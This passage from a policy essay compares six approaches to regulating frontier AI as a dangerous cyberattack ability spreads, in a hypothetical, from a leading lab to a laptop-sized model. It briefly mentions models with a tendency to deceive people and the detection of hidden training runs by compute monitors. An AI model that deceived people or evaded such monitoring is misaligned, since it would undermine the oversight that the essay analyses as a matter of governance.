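The other errors would occur even without decentralised training. Better algorithms allow the same abilities to be reached with compute below the threshold, even if only a few well-funded companies use those algorithms. Leading firms also use distillation and long reasoning, which the compute count partly misses. And the number of models above a fixed threshold grows fastest when the leaders keep spending more. Decentralisation would make each of these errors more serious, because more people could train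 a dangerous model below the threshold and more providers above it would need supervision.

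## Which rules would work under either outcome?

A rule that works if a few firms keep the lead can be useless if many small developers learn to build AI with dangerous abilities. In the first case, regulators mainly need to know what those few firms are building. In the second, most of the people who could do harm will never have dealt with a regulator.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the options. In month 0, a leading company tests its largest model yet, trained with 10^27 FLOP. The company discovers that the model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack without expert help. In month 6, a smaller company publishes an open-weight model that can do the same, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. In month 18, a small group teaches the skill to an existing 30-billion-parameter model, which runs on a good laptop, by training it on 100 billion tokens generated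 by the smaller company's model.

The gap in compute between the first two models is about the same as the estimated gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. The last step takes only 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $60,000 at Covenant-72B's price per FLOP.

### A compute line that moves with the frontier

A regulator could set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run and raise it as runs grow. The best argument for this is that regulators would have a steady, manageable number of new models to study, as Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests. Small developers would also not have to file anything.

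No law adjusts its compute threshold automatically. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an official review its threshold at least every two years, with a wait of at least 180 days before any change applied. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold in two years and about 56-fold after a further 180 days.

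The bill also requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official may only raise it.

In the hypothetical case, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute starts at 10^26 FLOP and covers the first model. By month 6 it rises to 2.2 × 10^26, more than twice the open-weight model's compute. By month 18 it reaches 1.1 × 10^27, more than the compute of the run in which the ability first appeared. The leading company could then train the same model again without any extra duties.

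### Triggers based on tested abilities

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale for the United States, modelled on the categories the government uses for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle germs. Federal agencies would define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards. A small model would be at the same level as a huge one if both could write the same cyberattack, so nobody would have to adjust the scale when algorithms improve.

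*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, raises the most serious objection to rules triggered by a model's dangerous abilities. If a developer takes on new duties whenever it finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look. Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the abilities may emerge during training, when a model is hardest to test.

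Outside examiners would have less reason to overlook problems. But they would still have to use compute or the developer's size to choose which models to test, so models that those measures miss would also go untested.

The EU already has a rule of this kind, which lets the Commission designate capable models below its threshold. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require models to meet government safety standards and evaluators to test them before a company used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress had passed it in month 0 of the case, those measures would take effect just as the laptop model appeared.

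The emergency power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act also depends on a finding of danger. On a preliminary finding, the government could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, and fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. But the open-weight model, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, is just below the bill's compute threshold, so the government couldn't suspend it no matter how dangerous it proved.

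An ability test would work well in month 0 if someone independent ran it. In month 6 it would help only if the law required testing before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. By month 18, examiners could give the laptop model the highest hazard rating, but nobody can guard copies on thousands of laptops. The remaining option is to restrict who may possess the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a restriction would seriously threaten personal liberty, and they doubt it would work without close international cooperation.

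### Duties based on a company's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their example, a developer takes on duties once it spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

AI companies have been compared to banks. The law can approve drugs product by product because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. With financial products, the law also supervises the bank, because a safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail. AI models can also become riskier after release, because companies keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them.

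Supervising the company also covers risks that don't come from any one large model. A rival government might steal a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one big one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations. A rule based on company spending would have covered it because OpenAI made it.

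Regulators would also no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could instead report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

California, New York and the federal FRONTIER Act all take company size into account, but only for developers that have also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent billions on many models below that threshold would escape these rules. Scott Franklin, one of the federal bill's sponsors, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

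Because the July bill counts only past spending, a newcomer spending $100 million a month would reach the $1 billion threshold after ten months. It would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework, so it could operate for 13 months without one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts planned spending, so it would cover the newcomer from the start.

A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to notice among the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier.

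A harder problem is that the rule doesn't cover everyone else. It covers the first developer, but it covers the second only if that company spends enough and the government has power over it, which is doubtful if the company is abroad. It doesn't cover the group that made the laptop model, which spent about 1/17,000 of the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the models behind the frontier.

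### Duties based on users or uses

A law can also regulate models according to how widely they are used. The EU's AI Act lists a model's reach among the criteria for systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. Reach is a sensible measure of the risk from accidents and attacks on the service, since one flaw in a very popular model can cause failures across the economy. It is a poor measure of the risk of misuse, because a criminal needs only one copy, and nobody has to register to run a downloaded model.

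Rules for particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, keep working if AI decentralises, because a bank has the same duties whether it rents a frontier model or runs a free one in its own office. Supporters add that these rules leave developers free to experiment. The EU has such rules for "high-risk" systems, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let American states keep theirs.

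They burden far more people. In early 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, housing finance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed both just to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees it. They also point out that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise in training, and that users can rarely detect or fix them.

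A rule about uses has no effect in month 0, because nobody is using the first model yet. It does apply in month 18, because breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software was used. But criminals don't comply with requirements such as impact assessments, so authorities mostly act after the damage is done.

Those harmed by AI incidents could at least warn each other. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) proposes that everyone involved with a model after its release, including the platforms that host it, should share the information others need to deal with incidents. Amazon and Microsoft, which run such platforms, supported the project behind the paper, though this proposal would give them more work.

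Meyers and colleagues found that the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents but puts no comparable duty on providers of other general-purpose models. The laptop model is one of these other models, and the group that modified it probably isn't even its provider under the Commission's guidelines. Training the original model took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP if its developer used 15 trillion tokens, and a modifier becomes the provider at a third of that, about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The group's training used 2% of this threshold, or roughly 4% if the compute used to generate the training text is included.

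### Controls on chips

As Ansari notes, governments can also deny people access to chips, which is much harder to do with algorithms and weights because those are only information. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

Ansari rates 20 possible controls by how soon they could work. Software can already recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic, and was right 95% of the time on one dataset from a supercomputing centre. But if one large job in a hundred is a training run, and the software is wrong equally often about both kinds of job, it raises 495 false alarms for every 95 training runs it finds. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide their training runs.

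Chips could count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. One design adds up to 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is under 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Space on the chip is therefore not an obstacle, but Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in month 0, the laptop model would be at least four years old before enough chips had meters.

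Export controls can take effect sooner, but they don't show a government where a chip goes after its sale. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

Even leaky controls can buy time. By the rough calculation used earlier for followers, in which effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, halving a follower's compute delays it by:

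ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months

The open-weight model would then arrive in month 9 instead of month 6, giving defenders 50% more time. Training the laptop model would be harder to prevent, because one server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its top speed, could do the group's training in about 65 days. Controls strict enough to stop that would have to cover ordinary universities and small businesses.

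Chip controls therefore suit a world in which dangerous models need large training runs. They also work best while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that period may end around the time the better controls are ready.

### Preparing for abilities that will spread

The remaining option is to limit the damage attacks do, regardless of who trained the model used. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models safe and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They have an interest in the subject because they were announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

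In this case, Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading company could use its lead to help software makers fix the flaws first. Ball and Ramakrishnan also support massive spending to protect critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread, and expect frontier models to be among the best tools for this.

Suppose a water company needs nine months to replace its vulnerable software. If it hears about the problem in month 0, it is exposed for three months after the open-weight model appears, but is safe from these particular flaws long before the laptop model appears. If the developer waits four months to disclose the flaws, the company is exposed for seven months instead.

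Other dangers need different defences. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks make it harder to turn any model's advice into a weapon. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, or split an order among several, so nearly all suppliers need to take part and share information. Against fraud, a bank can delay an unusual transfer and call the customer back on a known number. That works against a cloned voice from any model, but it annoys honest customers.

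The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 takes a similar approach by requiring makers of software and connected devices to deal with security flaws after a product is sold. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. According to Hashim and colleagues, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards in early December 2026, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the same sequence as in the case, where leading developers found a problem and defenders tried to fix it before the means to exploit it spread.

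The main objection is that defences may improve too slowly. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to replace its old equipment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) concludes that AI requires faster responses than anyone is prepared for. There is also more to protect every year because, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky in *Load-Bearing* (2026), operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

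Resilience can also become a vague promise. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests using indicators to assess how vulnerable a country is to advanced AI and how well it could cope. The share of hospitals that install an urgent software fix within a month would be a better indicator than the amount pledged.

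### The six approaches compared

| Approach | Takes effect | Main cost | If a few firms lead | If many small developers catch up | Can it act in month 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving compute line | Before training | Reports by the largest developers | Covers the leaders | Exempts nearly all of them | No |
| Tested abilities | After testing | Expert examiners | Works if outsiders do the testing | Too many models to test | Only by restricting possession |
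| Company size | When spending passes a limit | Audits and reports by large firms | Covers the leaders' models and conduct | Misses small spenders | No |
| Users or uses | On release or use | Paperwork for many businesses | Covers popular services | Still covers lawful users | Yes, mostly after harm |
| Chip controls | Before training | Lost sales and checks on customers | Slow down followers | Barely affect small training runs | No |
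| Resilience | As defenders finish each upgrade | Upgrades, screening and delays | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Yes, if the work is done |

Only the last approach can prevent harm in month 18 without controlling what people keep on their laptops. But it depends on someone learning about the danger early, and in month 0 only the leading company knows. The first three approaches can make that company look for dangerous abilities and report them. Chip controls can make others take longer to catch up.

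### Acting before we know which world is coming

Some people conclude that governments should regulate large developers now and review the rules regularly. AEI, an American think tank, thinks regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see learning about the risks as the main purpose of regulation for now. If the rules prove wrong, few companies will have borne the cost. Without waiting for a statute, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

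Others would rely less on developers and focus more on how people use AI and how well society copes when it goes wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, a country's gain from AI depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so recovering quickly matters as much as having the best models. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, and don't present resilience as a reason to leave developers alone.

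The two camps disagree mainly about whether a warning from a large developer would come early enough to be useful. That depends on how long the ability takes to spread and how long the defence takes to build. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within weeks, so six months' notice is plenty. Equipment in a power station may stay in use for decades, so no rule on developers will give its owner enough notice. Work on defences for this equipment has to start before any model has the ability. It would be worth doing even if a few firms kept the lead, because human criminals attack the same equipment.

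For weaknesses that people can fix quickly, rules on large developers are worth having even if they cover nobody else. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally, to a new official in the Commerce Department. To be useful in this case, that official would also need a fast and secure way to warn the people who maintain the software. If the warning took two months to reach them, they would lose a third of the time they had before the open-weight model arrived.
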